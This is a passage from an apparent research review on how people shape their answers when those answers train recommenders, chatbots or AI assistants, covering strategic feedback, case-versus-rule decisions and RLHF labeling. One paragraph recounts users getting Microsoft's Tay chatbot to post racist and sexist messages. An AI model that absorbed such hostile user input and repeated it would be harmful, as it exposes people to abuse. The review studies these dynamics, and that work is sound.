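A better test is whether information about how the algorithm learns had more effect on people who expected recommendations from it, as it should if people adapt to get better recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no sign of this, which they call surprising. People who expected nothing in return adjusted their use of the buttons about as much as people who expected recommendations, as they would if both groups were following a hint. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference between the groups as large as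 the effect of the information itself.

The promise of recommendations is better evidence of strategy than the hints are. It increased feedback even among people who had heard nothing about how the algorithm learned. It also led people who often use music services to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among people who rarely use them. Frequent users presumably care more about good recommendations, and there is no obvious reason why they would be more obedient.

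### Exaggerating what sets a person apart

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports an earlier survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% of whom said they did things to influence their future feed. Asked what would change if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, nine said they would watch videos they currently avoid because these would clog their feed, and another nine said they would explore more. All 18 were apparently passing up videos because of what the algorithm might learn.

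People often had crude theories of how the algorithm worked. When the researchers asked participants what to watch to get more sports videos, most picked clips about trimming beards or losing weight. Over half explained such choices by the gender the content is traditionally aimed at. An overseer who wants to steer a predictor also has to guess which cases it will treat as similar, and she could guess just as badly.

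Haupt and colleagues then built a signaling model, in which people act partly to reveal who they are. The platform first shows each user a mix of videos and then recommends one type based on what she watched. Suppose most users like sports, a smaller group likes woodworking instead, and everyone likes comedy. Watching a dull woodworking video lowers a woodworker's enjoyment by one point, but it also makes the platform ten percentage points more likely to recognize her as a woodworker. If being recognized would later add 20 points to her enjoyment, her expected gain of two points exceeds the one-point loss, so she should watch it. For the same reason, she should skip a comedy clip she would enjoy if watching it makes her look like a sports fan.

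These numbers are invented, but Haupt and colleagues predict both distortions for minorities. Their worked example doesn't fully support this, because the platform in it recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched no majority or mainstream ones. A user who skips those therefore has no reason to sit through minority videos she dislikes. They also prove a more general theorem that doesn't depend on the example. When a platform assumes that people watch what they like, and certain other conditions hold, some users do better by distorting what they watch if they care enough about later recommendations.

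This exaggeration can hurt the rest of the group. If woodworkers watch every woodworking video, the platform learns to identify them by that habit and no longer recognizes a woodworker who watches only the good videos. Similarly, a pragmatic learner that assumes its overseer is exaggerating will misinterpret her answers if she is honest.

One remedy Haupt and colleagues propose is an automatic private mode. The platform promises to ignore what people watch in some category, such as comedy, so that they can enjoy it without consequences. This leaves the platform with less information for making recommendations.

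The retailer could offer its overseer something similar by adding a box marked "this customer only." She could then pay the day-32 refund without teaching the assistant that the deadline is flexible. This would work in an ordinary system that carries out her answer, but not under counterfactual oversight, where her answer is used only as training data.

### Training other people's feeds

Many recommenders use the behavior of similar people to predict what someone wants, so users can also influence what strangers see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 users of such platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), and 32 said they had engaged with or avoided content to affect other people's feeds. Some users do this to promote creators whose work they think the platform suppresses. The figure covers any attempt to influence others, whether or not the user was trying to help.

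In one model, a platform with limited data learns what the majority likes but misses the tastes of a small group. Members of the majority can correct this by rating one of the group's favorite items higher than they actually like it. If they raise the rating too little, nothing changes, and if they raise it too much, the platform mistakes them for members of the small group. Within the right range, the small group gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

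Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult fiction, then retrained it after adding niche books to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular titles. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved, with very little loss of overall accuracy. The researchers changed the data themselves, so the simulation shows what coordinated readers could achieve, but few campaigns could recruit such a large share of those who prefer popular titles.

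The Frankfurt dictators, by contrast, didn't become significantly more generous when their choices also trained an algorithm for a later pair. The 32 people in the survey were reporting on everything they had ever done online, so a single like meant to train the algorithm would have been enough to count. Generosity also cost the dictators money, while a like takes almost no effort. An overseer is probably closer to the TikTok user in this respect, since she loses nothing personally by answering with future customers in mind.

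Users can also train a system to fail. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, so they weren't evidence of learning. The formal models assume that people misreport to bring a system closer to what they want, but Tay's attackers didn't want to use the result. A retailer whose assistant learned from customers would have to guard against such people, though an overseer appointed by the retailer would have little reason to behave like them.

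### Whether the efforts work

Strategic users may be wasting their time if the algorithm responds little to what they do. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how TikTok's main feed responds to signs of disinterest. They used automated accounts and developed a way to copy an account's viewing history to new ones, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently.

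The researchers first trained each account's feed toward one topic by searching for the topic, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every video on it among the next 200 in the feed. Cooking made up 44.5% of the feed for an account trained this way, compared with 8.5% for one that skipped everything. Sports betting rose from 1.5% to 44.5%.

The study then used copies of a cooking account to test different ways of changing the feed. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed when they were still watched, 16% when they were skipped, and 4.75% when they were marked "Not Interested." In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and betting, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

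The effects were often temporary. In the last stage, some accounts went back to watching the topic they had rejected, and the feed then showed them significantly more of it than it showed accounts that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after "Not Interested." Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which fits a user who is trying to stop gambling, but if a user has started to enjoy cooking again, the feed is following a real change in what she likes. She can't use the button to indicate which case applies, but she could write an instruction that includes "even if I start watching these again."

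Real people may have less success than the automated accounts, which rejected every video on the topic that they recognized, 200 videos in a row. People get distracted and have other interests. The "Not Interested" button appears only when a user opens the "Share" menu or holds a finger on the video, and many may not know it exists. Users in earlier studies complained that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues accept that these complaints may be justified, since an effect can be statistically significant and still fall short of what people expect.

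### What people hold back from chatbots

Chatbot users train models through their chats, though mostly not on purpose. Researchers at Stanford (2025) found that six leading developers all train on users' chats by default. Many chatbots also have a memory that stores details about a user for later conversations. One person's chats are a tiny share of the data for a future model but nearly all the data for her own chatbot's memory, so she has much more reason to be careful about memory than about training.

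Chatbot users don't seem to worry much about companies training models on their chats. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 regular chatbot users in the UK, and 76% had heard that companies might do this. Training concerned them the least of ten privacy scenarios, and 74% were at most slightly concerned about it. Only 27% had removed sensitive details from their prompts, and 7% had opted out of training.

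Awareness may be lower among the general public. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that companies use chats for training. CyberInsider reports that the survey questioned 1,944 American adults in June 2026. DuckDuckGo offers a more private chatbot service, so it has an interest in the result.

People do withhold information from chatbots, which may reduce what the models learn, but they apparently do it to protect themselves rather than to influence training. In the UK survey, 93% were not at all willing to share banking details, even if these were relevant to the task. The scenarios that worried people most included a chatbot tricking someone into revealing such details and a credit agency using their chats.

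Evidence of withholding is stronger among people whose work becomes training data, because it comes from what they did and includes a comparison group. In 2020 Unsplash, a site for sharing photographs, released 25,000 images for commercial AI research. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) compared contributors whose images were in the release with those whose images weren't. Contributors whose images were included left the site at a higher rate than usual, and uploads slowed substantially. People who oversee an AI assistant may respond differently, because photographers may lose income to AI, while an overseer who stops answering loses her say in what the assistant does.

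The evidence on memory comes mostly from small interview studies. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) looked at how personal information affects the software ChatGPT writes. Some of its 20 participants said they might become more selective about what they share, while others welcomed memory if it led to useful personalization. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found that users of AI companions who tried to manage an agent's memory mostly did so by being careful about what they said, but that people also revealed more over time because they felt their companion remembered them.

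Experiments haven't settled which reaction is more common. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to chatbots with or without memory for five days of conversations about relationships. They report differences in how people shared information, but participants didn't learn which version they had used until the end, so the study tests the effect of memory, not of knowing about it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) did change what people saw, by adding a privacy notice to the screen, but it had only ten students, too few to measure an effect precisely.

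According to Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, at least two providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a user's decision to opt out of training for the whole conversation. A user who knew this might stop rating her most personal conversations, and the developer would then get less feedback on the conversations people most want to keep private.

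Few users seem to directly ask a chatbot to remember something. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved and found that only 4% came from an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that." The count relied on keywords, so it could have missed requests worded differently, but most of the content in these memories evidently came from remarks about the task at hand.

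The exceptions resemble an overseer's general instructions. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study of disabled people, seven participants described telling an assistant what they needed from it. One mentioned sometimes being fatigued and told it not to give instructions that involved switching between windows. Participants often described a need without naming their disability. The resulting rule covers many future cases, but the user leaves out the reason for it, so the assistant has less information to use in cases the rule doesn't mention.

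### From a personal feed to an overseer's answers

Most of these people were shaping their own recommendations or responses. If a TikTok user misjudges the algorithm, she notices that her videos are dull and tries something else. The retailer's overseer may never see how the assistant handles cases she wasn't asked about, so she is less likely to discover that a strategic answer has backfired.

She also has to justify her answers to other people. Nobody checks whether a listener really enjoyed a Blink-182 song, but a manager might ask why she refused a customer she would normally have paid. Having to explain herself could discourage her from misreporting, or just encourage her to find a respectable reason for doing it. None of these studies tested what happens when someone else reviews the answers.

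The habit of thinking ahead seems more likely to carry over. People who have spent years managing their feeds may treat any system that collects their opinions as if it will give them more of whatever they approve of. How they do this should depend on what the system lets them say. The listener who pressed "like" on a song she hated had no button for "not this song, but more punk." If she could have typed that, she would have had no reason to press "like," and the system would have learned both her opinion of the song and what she wanted to hear next.

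## Survey and economics research on deciding one case or setting a policy

People gave answers that covered many cases long before machines learned from them. Doctors write treatment guidelines, residents answer surveys that guide public spending, and judges write opinions that bind later courts. Researchers have compared such answers with decisions about a single case.

### One patient or a group of patients

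In 1990 the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky gave doctors clinical problems that described either a single patient or a group of similar patients. When asked about one tired college student, 30% of the doctors would order an inexpensive extra blood test, compared with 17% when asked about a group of such students. Doctors who considered an individual were also more inclined to spend time examining the patient directly.

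Redelmeier and Tversky concluded that doctors give more weight to a patient's personal concerns when they picture one person and to general effectiveness when they picture a group. If the retailer's overseer thinks the same way, she might pay the day-32 customer but refuse a policy of paying everyone like him.

People can reasonably decide a single case differently from a policy, because risks can average out over many cases. Suppose that paying a certain kind of late refund is equally likely to bring the retailer $200 in future business or to cost it $100. A cautious overseer might refuse a single request. But over 100 independent requests, the chance of an overall loss is only about one in 2,300, so she should approve the policy. Studies of money gambles find that people tend to move closer to the option with the best average result when they consider many plays.

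The medical results went the other way. Students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment with good average results for one woman with a blood condition than for many women. One possible reason is that a woman harmed by the treatment gains nothing when it helps someone else, whereas a retailer's gains can offset its losses. In a 1992 study, Redelmeier and Tversky asked physicians and students about a single patient with chronic knee pain, whose good and bad results do add up over time. Respondents were more willing to recommend the risky treatment when they considered repeated treatments.

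The 1990 finding may not be reliable, as DeKay, Nickerson and colleagues could not replicate it in 2000. Its participants also read an explicit question about a group, whereas an overseer reads about one customer and has to remember that others depend on her answer, so any effect on her could be weaker.

### Stating a choice for every contingency

Experimental economists often ask people to decide before they know which case they face. Under the strategy method, a responder in the ultimatum game says whether she would accept each possible offer. The other player's actual offer then determines which of her answers counts. Under the direct-response method, she sees the offer first and then accepts or rejects it.

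In theory, the two methods should produce the same answers. Suppose contingency i has probability pᵢ, and her answer aᵢ would give her a payoff of uᵢ(aᵢ). Her expected payoff is

p₁u₁(a₁) + p₂u₂(a₂) + ... + pₙuₙ(aₙ).

Each answer appears in only one term, so the best answer to a $2 offer is the same whether she gives it before or after the offer is made. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method* states more generally that the methods are strategically equivalent if the payoffs under one are an affine transformation of the payoffs under the other (a fixed multiple plus a fixed amount). The condition would fail if, for example, a responder wanted to think of herself as fair and so cared about her answers to offers that never came.

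Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 experimental comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine gave mixed results. People punished others less under the strategy method, in which they stated their choices in advance. But every treatment effect found with the strategy method also appeared with the direct-response method.

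The result on punishment matters for the ultimatum games in which people trained an AI, because rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer and participants responded to offers one at a time. They might have rejected fewer offers if they had set a minimum acceptable offer before the game began. A retailer's overseer could likewise be harder on a rude customer whose message she has just read than on rude customers in general.

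The strategy method resembles random querying because any answer may be the one that counts, so people have a reason to take each one seriously. But its stakes are much lower, because if ten offers are equally likely, each answer has a one-in-ten chance of affecting one game, whereas an overseer's answer can count for as much as 100,000 cases.

A bigger difference is that the strategy method keeps answers separate. A responder's answer about a $2 offer doesn't affect what happens if she is offered $3. A predictor uses her answer about one case to decide others, so each answer appears in many terms of the sum, and the argument for answering each case on its merits no longer holds. The broad agreement that Brandts and Charness found therefore suggests that deciding in advance often changes little by itself, but it doesn't show how people answer when one answer affects other cases.

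### Programming a vehicle before it acts

People who program a machine also decide in advance, and they know their decision will last. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied this with self-driving vehicles in a social dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The research involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

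Participants programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they themselves did when driving. De Melo and colleagues attribute this to short-term rewards, which stand out less when people program a vehicle than when they drive it. Personal experience also influenced how people programmed the machines, and the effect extended beyond vehicles.

Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the researchers had expected the opposite. Earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to think that people represented by an AI might become more selfish.

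*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar result from a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their actions to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would, so optimism about the agents can't explain the improvement.

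People don't always behave better when they act through machines, since those choosing a machine's training data or goals may use it to cheat. In the vehicle and group games, cooperating meant giving up a short-term gain, and programming made that gain less tempting. An overseer usually has no such gain to give up. The retailer pays for the day-32 refund, and the overseer is more likely to feel sympathy or annoyance in the moment. Deciding in advance might weaken those feelings too, but neither experiment tested that.

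### Survey answers that may change policy

Economists often estimate the value of something nobody sells, such as a cleaner river, by asking people what they would pay for it. Critics say the answers are worthless because answering commits people to nothing. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, instead worked out how a rational person would answer if the survey might influence policy.

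Economists who study surveys call a question consequential if the respondent cares what an agency does and thinks her answer could affect it. If either condition fails, every answer is equally good for her, and economic theory can't predict which she will give.

Suppose a city asks residents whether to build a park that would raise everyone's taxes by t dollars, and one resident values the park at v dollars. If her "yes" makes the park more likely by a probability of δ, it changes her expected gain by

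δ(v − t).

This is positive whenever the park is worth more to her than the tax, however small δ is, so she does best to answer honestly whether she is one of 40 respondents or one of 40,000. The result depends on the tax being compulsory and on the survey offering only two options. Other formats can reward dishonest answers.

| Question | Best answer for a rational respondent |
|---|---|
| "Should the city build this park and raise everyone's taxes by $50?" | The truth |
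| "Would you donate $50 toward a park?" | "Yes," if she would like the park, because this encourages the fundraiser and she can still decide not to give |
| "Would you buy this new product for $50?" | "Yes," if she might want it, because this makes the company more likely to sell it |
| "What is the most you would pay for the park?" | A high figure if she thinks it only affects whether the city builds the park, but a low one if she thinks it sets her own bill |
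| "Which of these three parks should the city build?" | Her second choice, if her favorite has no chance of winning |

In earlier work with the economist Mark Machina, Carson and Groves argued that incentives make survey answers interpretable, whereas many survey researchers had treated strategic behavior as a defect. A researcher who knows which answers a question format encourages can adjust for that. If people have no reason to give one answer over another, the researcher has no such basis for interpreting their answers.

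Most surveys ask a series of questions, which gives people more room to answer strategically. In 2012 the economists Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau worked out general conditions under which people answering a series of yes-or-no questions still do best by being honest. Roughly, an answer to one question must not affect how the agency decides the others.

They also ran a field experiment on a public good, in versions ranging from binding decisions involving real money to survey answers with no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer a survey truthfully even when no money changes hands, if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Carson and Groves's formula implies that any chance above zero is enough, but people seem to need a larger one, perhaps because thinking about a question takes effort. A labeler who thinks her ratings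 will barely count among millions of others might therefore answer carelessly, even though she has nothing to gain by lying.

Knowing that more questions are coming may not by itself make people answer strategically. Field surveys that compared a single vote with a series of votes found no sign that it did. Answers did change as people worked through the series, either because they were learning what they wanted or because they were becoming strategic.

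Training a predictor breaks the condition that questions stay separate, because each answer is meant to affect other cases. The retailer can avoid part of the problem by asking about the policy itself, as in "Should the assistant pay refunds that are two days late?" This is close to the question about the park and the tax, as long as the assistant uses the reply only for those refunds. An overseer who opposes the policy can then honestly say no, whatever she would do for this customer.

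### When people have to justify an answer

Surveys like these are anonymous, but an overseer may have to explain her answers to a manager or an auditor. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people judge and choose when they expect to justify themselves to others.

People who know what their audience thinks often shift toward its opinion. If they don't know, they have no safe opinion to adopt, and they may look for flaws in their own reasoning before someone else finds them. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that this self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask how people reached their judgment, and cares more about that than about the outcome.

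People who expect to justify their views tend to acknowledge more than one side of an issue, either because they have thought harder or because they want to avoid looking foolish. An experiment that Tetlock ran in the 1980s helps to tell these explanations apart. People read evidence from a murder case in different orders, and those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. This bias disappeared among people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but persisted among those who found out only afterwards. Wanting to sound balanced would have affected both groups, so the early warning must have changed how people took in the evidence.

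Accountability can also draw people to compromises, which are easy to defend, and they may put off a decision or pass it to someone else. It can lead them to give weight to irrelevant details too. In another experiment, Tetlock and a colleague asked people to predict students' grades, given the hours they studied and some details unrelated to grades. The unrelated details had more influence on people who expected to justify their predictions. Similarly, an overseer who has to explain her decisions might make a refund depend on how politely the customer wrote, because she feels expected to consider everything.

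Counting hedges would therefore be a poor measure of careful thought. "It depends on the circumstances" and "Ask me again if the item cost more than $200" are both hedged, but the assistant can learn which circumstances matter only from the second. A researcher could instead check whether each condition would change the overseer's decision in some realistic case, and whether she keeps to it when such a case comes up.

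Professionals may also know better than laboratory participants what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. If the retailer's overseer knows that her manager is worried about the cost of refunds, requiring her to explain each answer could make her stricter without making her more thoughtful.

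None of this shows that people hedge because a predictor learns from them. An overseer will never have to defend her answers to the predictor, but knowing about it might make her think of the people she will have to defend them to, such as a colleague who later asks why the assistant refused so many customers. If so, any hedging should depend on whether anyone can trace the assistant's behavior back to her answers.

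### Does the case in front of a judge distort the rule?

Judges in common-law countries work under conditions much like an overseer's. They decide one dispute at a time, and the reasons they give guide later courts. Lawyers have traditionally seen this as a strength, because a judge can see from a real dispute what a rule would do in practice. But the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that the case at hand is more likely to distort a rule than to improve it.

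He starts from the fact that anyone who makes a rule has to imagine the cases it will cover. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common something is if an example comes easily to mind, and the example that comes most easily to a judge's mind is the case she is hearing. That case also serves as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and it draws attention to whichever of its features happen to stand out.

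Most judges deciding a case want a fair result for the people in front of them, so they tend to choose the rule that leads to it most directly, even if that rule will produce bad results later.

Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1964. A powerful Alabama official had won a libel judgment against the newspaper, and such judgments threatened to cripple the civil rights movement. The Court, which had almost no experience with libel, ruled that public officials can win only if the publisher knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Schauer doubts that the same judges would have chosen this rule if simply asked for one about libel and public figures, though he doesn't claim that it is wrong. He notes that no other country adopted it in the next 40 years.

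Later cases may not correct a distorted rule. People with clear cases usually settle out of court, so judges mostly see disputes that either side could win. If a rule works 99% of the time and only the other 1% reaches a court, judges may wrongly think it needs changing. And if a bad rule is clear, the people it harms may see no point in suing, so courts get few chances to fix it.

Schauer acknowledges that his examples show only that such distortion can happen, not how often. Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that gives the argument some firmer support. Participants judged whether someone was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material online, which depended partly on whether an internet bulletin board is like a newspaper. Those who read good things about the defendant's character tended to find in his favor. They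 also changed their minds about the newspaper comparison to fit that verdict, even though it was a general question unrelated to his character.

Judges know that their reasons will bind other courts, but if Schauer is right, they still build rules around the case at hand. That would be evidence against the idea that people adjust their answers once they know how widely those answers will apply. The guides in the mushroom study were much better at looking ahead, but their task was far simpler than predicting future disputes.

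Rachlinski accepts much of this but argues that making rules without a case has its own failings, so neither method is better in general. When legislators restrict a business practice, they tend to see the restriction only as a benefit to consumers and a burden on companies. Courts hear suits brought by companies against consumers as well as the reverse. Different courts also try different rules, appeal courts review them, and the sensible ones can gradually prevail.

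Legislators can also fit a law too closely to one striking story. In the late 1970s toxic waste began leaking into homes at Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with a law making anyone who had dumped waste at a site, and the site's past and present owners, liable for cleaning it up. The law suited Love Canal, where a single company, still solvent, had dumped the waste and many families lived nearby, but it suited other sites much less well, particularly if some of the companies had gone bankrupt or the land was undeveloped. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous waste sites as the country's 16th most serious environmental problem, although the public ranked them first.

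Rachlinski compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches its original data so closely that it predicts new data badly. Statisticians can measure how well a model fits, but legislatures have no established test of whether a law fits the wider problem.

His defense of courts depends on there being many courts. He concedes that it doesn't apply to the US Supreme Court, which has no equal to learn from and no higher court to correct it. A single overseer is in the same position, because if she builds a rule around an unusual customer, nobody else's answers will reveal the mistake.

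In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin agrees with Schauer that a live dispute is more likely to distort a rule than to improve it, but she thinks ordinary legal habits partly make up for this. Judges search earlier decisions for a rule to follow or a similar case to compare. Even if they find nothing binding, they come across other sets of facts, including some in which the existing rule worked well. Sherwin suggests that one or a few such examples may be enough to keep the current case from dominating a judge's thinking, though she has no data on this. Looking at earlier cases in this way could help even someone deciding alone.

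### Asking overseers about cases, rules or both

Random querying removes one of the problems Schauer describes. An overseer who sees a random sample of refund requests, instead of only those that led to complaints, will mostly see requests that the existing policy handles well. A developer can bring the problem back by choosing the cases the predictor is least certain about, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips. Answers to such cases each improve the predictor more, but the cases could make the overseer think the whole policy is failing. Telling her how the system chose each case, and how common such cases are, might help.

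Counterfactual oversight should also reduce the pressure she feels to do right by the customer, since her answer doesn't directly affect that customer's case. It may not do so in practice, because she still reads the customer's message, and participants in Holyoak and Simon's experiment were swayed by a defendant's character even though no real verdict depended on them.

Asking only for rules avoids some of these distortions but creates others. The overseer may still imagine a single vivid customer, or leave out exceptions she would recognize at once in a real case. Schauer admits that people who make rules without a case can fixate on an example from memory. He also advises courts to decide early cases narrowly and wait for more experience before announcing a rule. A retailer can do the same by treating the first few answers about a new kind of request as one-off decisions.

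A form with separate spaces for the case and the rule would collect more information than a box marked "this customer only." The overseer could write "Pay this customer" in one space and "In general, refuse after 30 days" in the other. If the two answers conflict, the assistant can ask what makes this customer different, and her reply may supply a condition missing from the rule.

The order of the questions probably matters. An overseer who decides the case first may write a rule to justify that decision, while one who writes the rule first may feel bound to apply it. The retailer could randomize the order and compare the resulting rules. If the rules are more lenient when a sympathetic customer's case comes first, the case is influencing them.

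Before a rule takes effect, the assistant could also show the overseer what the rule would do to a random sample of past requests. This would give her something like the judge's search through earlier cases, and the test of fit that legislatures lack. Seeing cases side by side can itself change people's judgments. In a study by Cass Sunstein and colleagues that Rachlinski describes, people who each considered only one case set higher punitive damages for an outrageous fraud than for a serious injury from a dangerous product. When people considered both cases together, they set higher damages for the injury.

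The sample has to be large enough to include the exceptions. If 2% of requests are exceptions to a rule, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. If only one request in 10,000 is an exception, a sample of 150 has about a 1.5% chance. The overseer would have to think of exceptions that rare herself, or tell the assistant to ask her again when a request looks unlike any in the sample.

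## Labeling experiments on how a question's purpose changes the label

The retailer could ask its overseer only for facts, rather than for a decision or a rule. She would say whether a returned jacket looks worn, and the assistant would apply a written policy of refusing worn items. This assumes that her description wouldn't change if she were also judging the customer, but labeling experiments suggest that it might.

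### Describing an item and judging it

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested the assumption with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned anything that had at least one of three features. A dog broke the building's rules, for example, if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

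The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, and 20 people labeled each item under each version of the task. One group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone reported at least one feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict. The first method produces factual labels and the second normative labels, and the two should logically match.

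The two groups' labels didn't match under any of the four codes. Factual labels produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals on which at least 20% of the factual labelers disagreed with the rest, the figure was 63%.

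The gap also appeared in models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested them on new items with normative labels. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often reported violations that people hadn't found. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. If the retailer's assistant inferred refusals from the overseer's descriptions, it would probably refuse some customers she would have paid.

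A third group described the same features with a hint about the setting, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting." This tested whether the factual labelers had only lacked context, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a nightclub. The third group's labels still differed from the normative ones, and for meals and dogs the hint made no significant difference. This is the closest the experiment came to telling people what their descriptions were for, but the hint didn't include what would happen as a result of their answers.

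Carelessness could account for some of the gap, because three questions give a person three chances to say "yes" by mistake. If someone wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, the if-then rule produces a false violation 14% of the time. But the normative group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when each was taken individually, which this arithmetic can't explain. The order of the questions doesn't seem to be responsible either. In a check on part of the data, verdicts were much the same whether people gave them before or after considering the features.

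Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging because a wrong verdict could hurt someone, while a wrong description is only inaccurate. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a probability p that a dog is too large. Let F be the harm of wrongly reporting a violation and M the harm of missing one. She should report it only if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

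p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she needs to be more than 50% sure. If a false report is twice as bad as the other mistake, she needs to be more than 67% sure. So she can see the same dog in the same way and still answer differently.

Under this explanation, an overseer who is already judging violations shouldn't change her threshold when she learns that her answer will train a predictor, because both kinds of mistake become more harmful by the same factor. Learning this could matter more to someone who thought she was only describing things, because she might realize that a verdict depends on her description.

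### Whose view the label should record

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws a different distinction. The descriptive approach encourages labelers to give their own views, so that researchers can study how beliefs vary. The prescriptive approach asks labelers to apply a single view set out in written guidelines, as a social media company might when enforcing its content policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should choose one or the other, because otherwise the labels neither capture a range of beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

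To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures how much people agree beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
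| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines produced the agreement. Asking about criteria instead of personal feelings didn't increase agreement by itself, and people given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views. A developer who tells labelers to consider what the system needs, without saying what that is, might likewise see little change. The published comparison measures agreement, so it doesn't show whether any group labeled more harshly on average.

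In Balagopalan and colleagues' terms, all three groups gave factual labels, because they classified posts without deciding whether any post broke a platform's rules. The two distinctions are separate, and a developer has to make a choice about each.

These choices also affect which answers count as strategic. If the retailer asks its overseer for her own view and she refuses a customer she would gladly pay, she is misreporting. A contractor who was asked to apply the written policy, and refuses the same customer because the policy requires it, is doing what the retailer asked even if he disagrees with the policy.

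Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles a labeler might have. The labeler may be extending the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for, so they can overrule her whenever they disagree. She may be providing evidence, either about a fact or about what her community thinks. Or she may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as one member of a group that represents the public.

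The wording of a question can suggest what role the labeler has. According to Coyne, "Which best fits company policy?" suggests that the labeler stands in for the designers. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" mentions how the developer will use the answer, which invites her to exercise authority. He argues this from the meaning of the questions and doesn't test it on labelers.

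If Coyne is right, telling people that their answers train a model could change the question they think they are answering. Someone who was reporting that a joke offended her may start deciding whether anyone should be able to see it. Her label could change even though both answers are sincere, and a researcher who compared informed and uninformed labelers might mistake the change for strategic answering.

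Outsiders would struggle to check how often this happens in practice. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) critically read OpenAI's public reports and product documentation since 2017 and concluded that developers disclose too little about RLHF for people with different values to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

An RLHF algorithm needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people's values determine their choices. The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward earned during the clip. An alternative model assumes that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions were closer to the best available.

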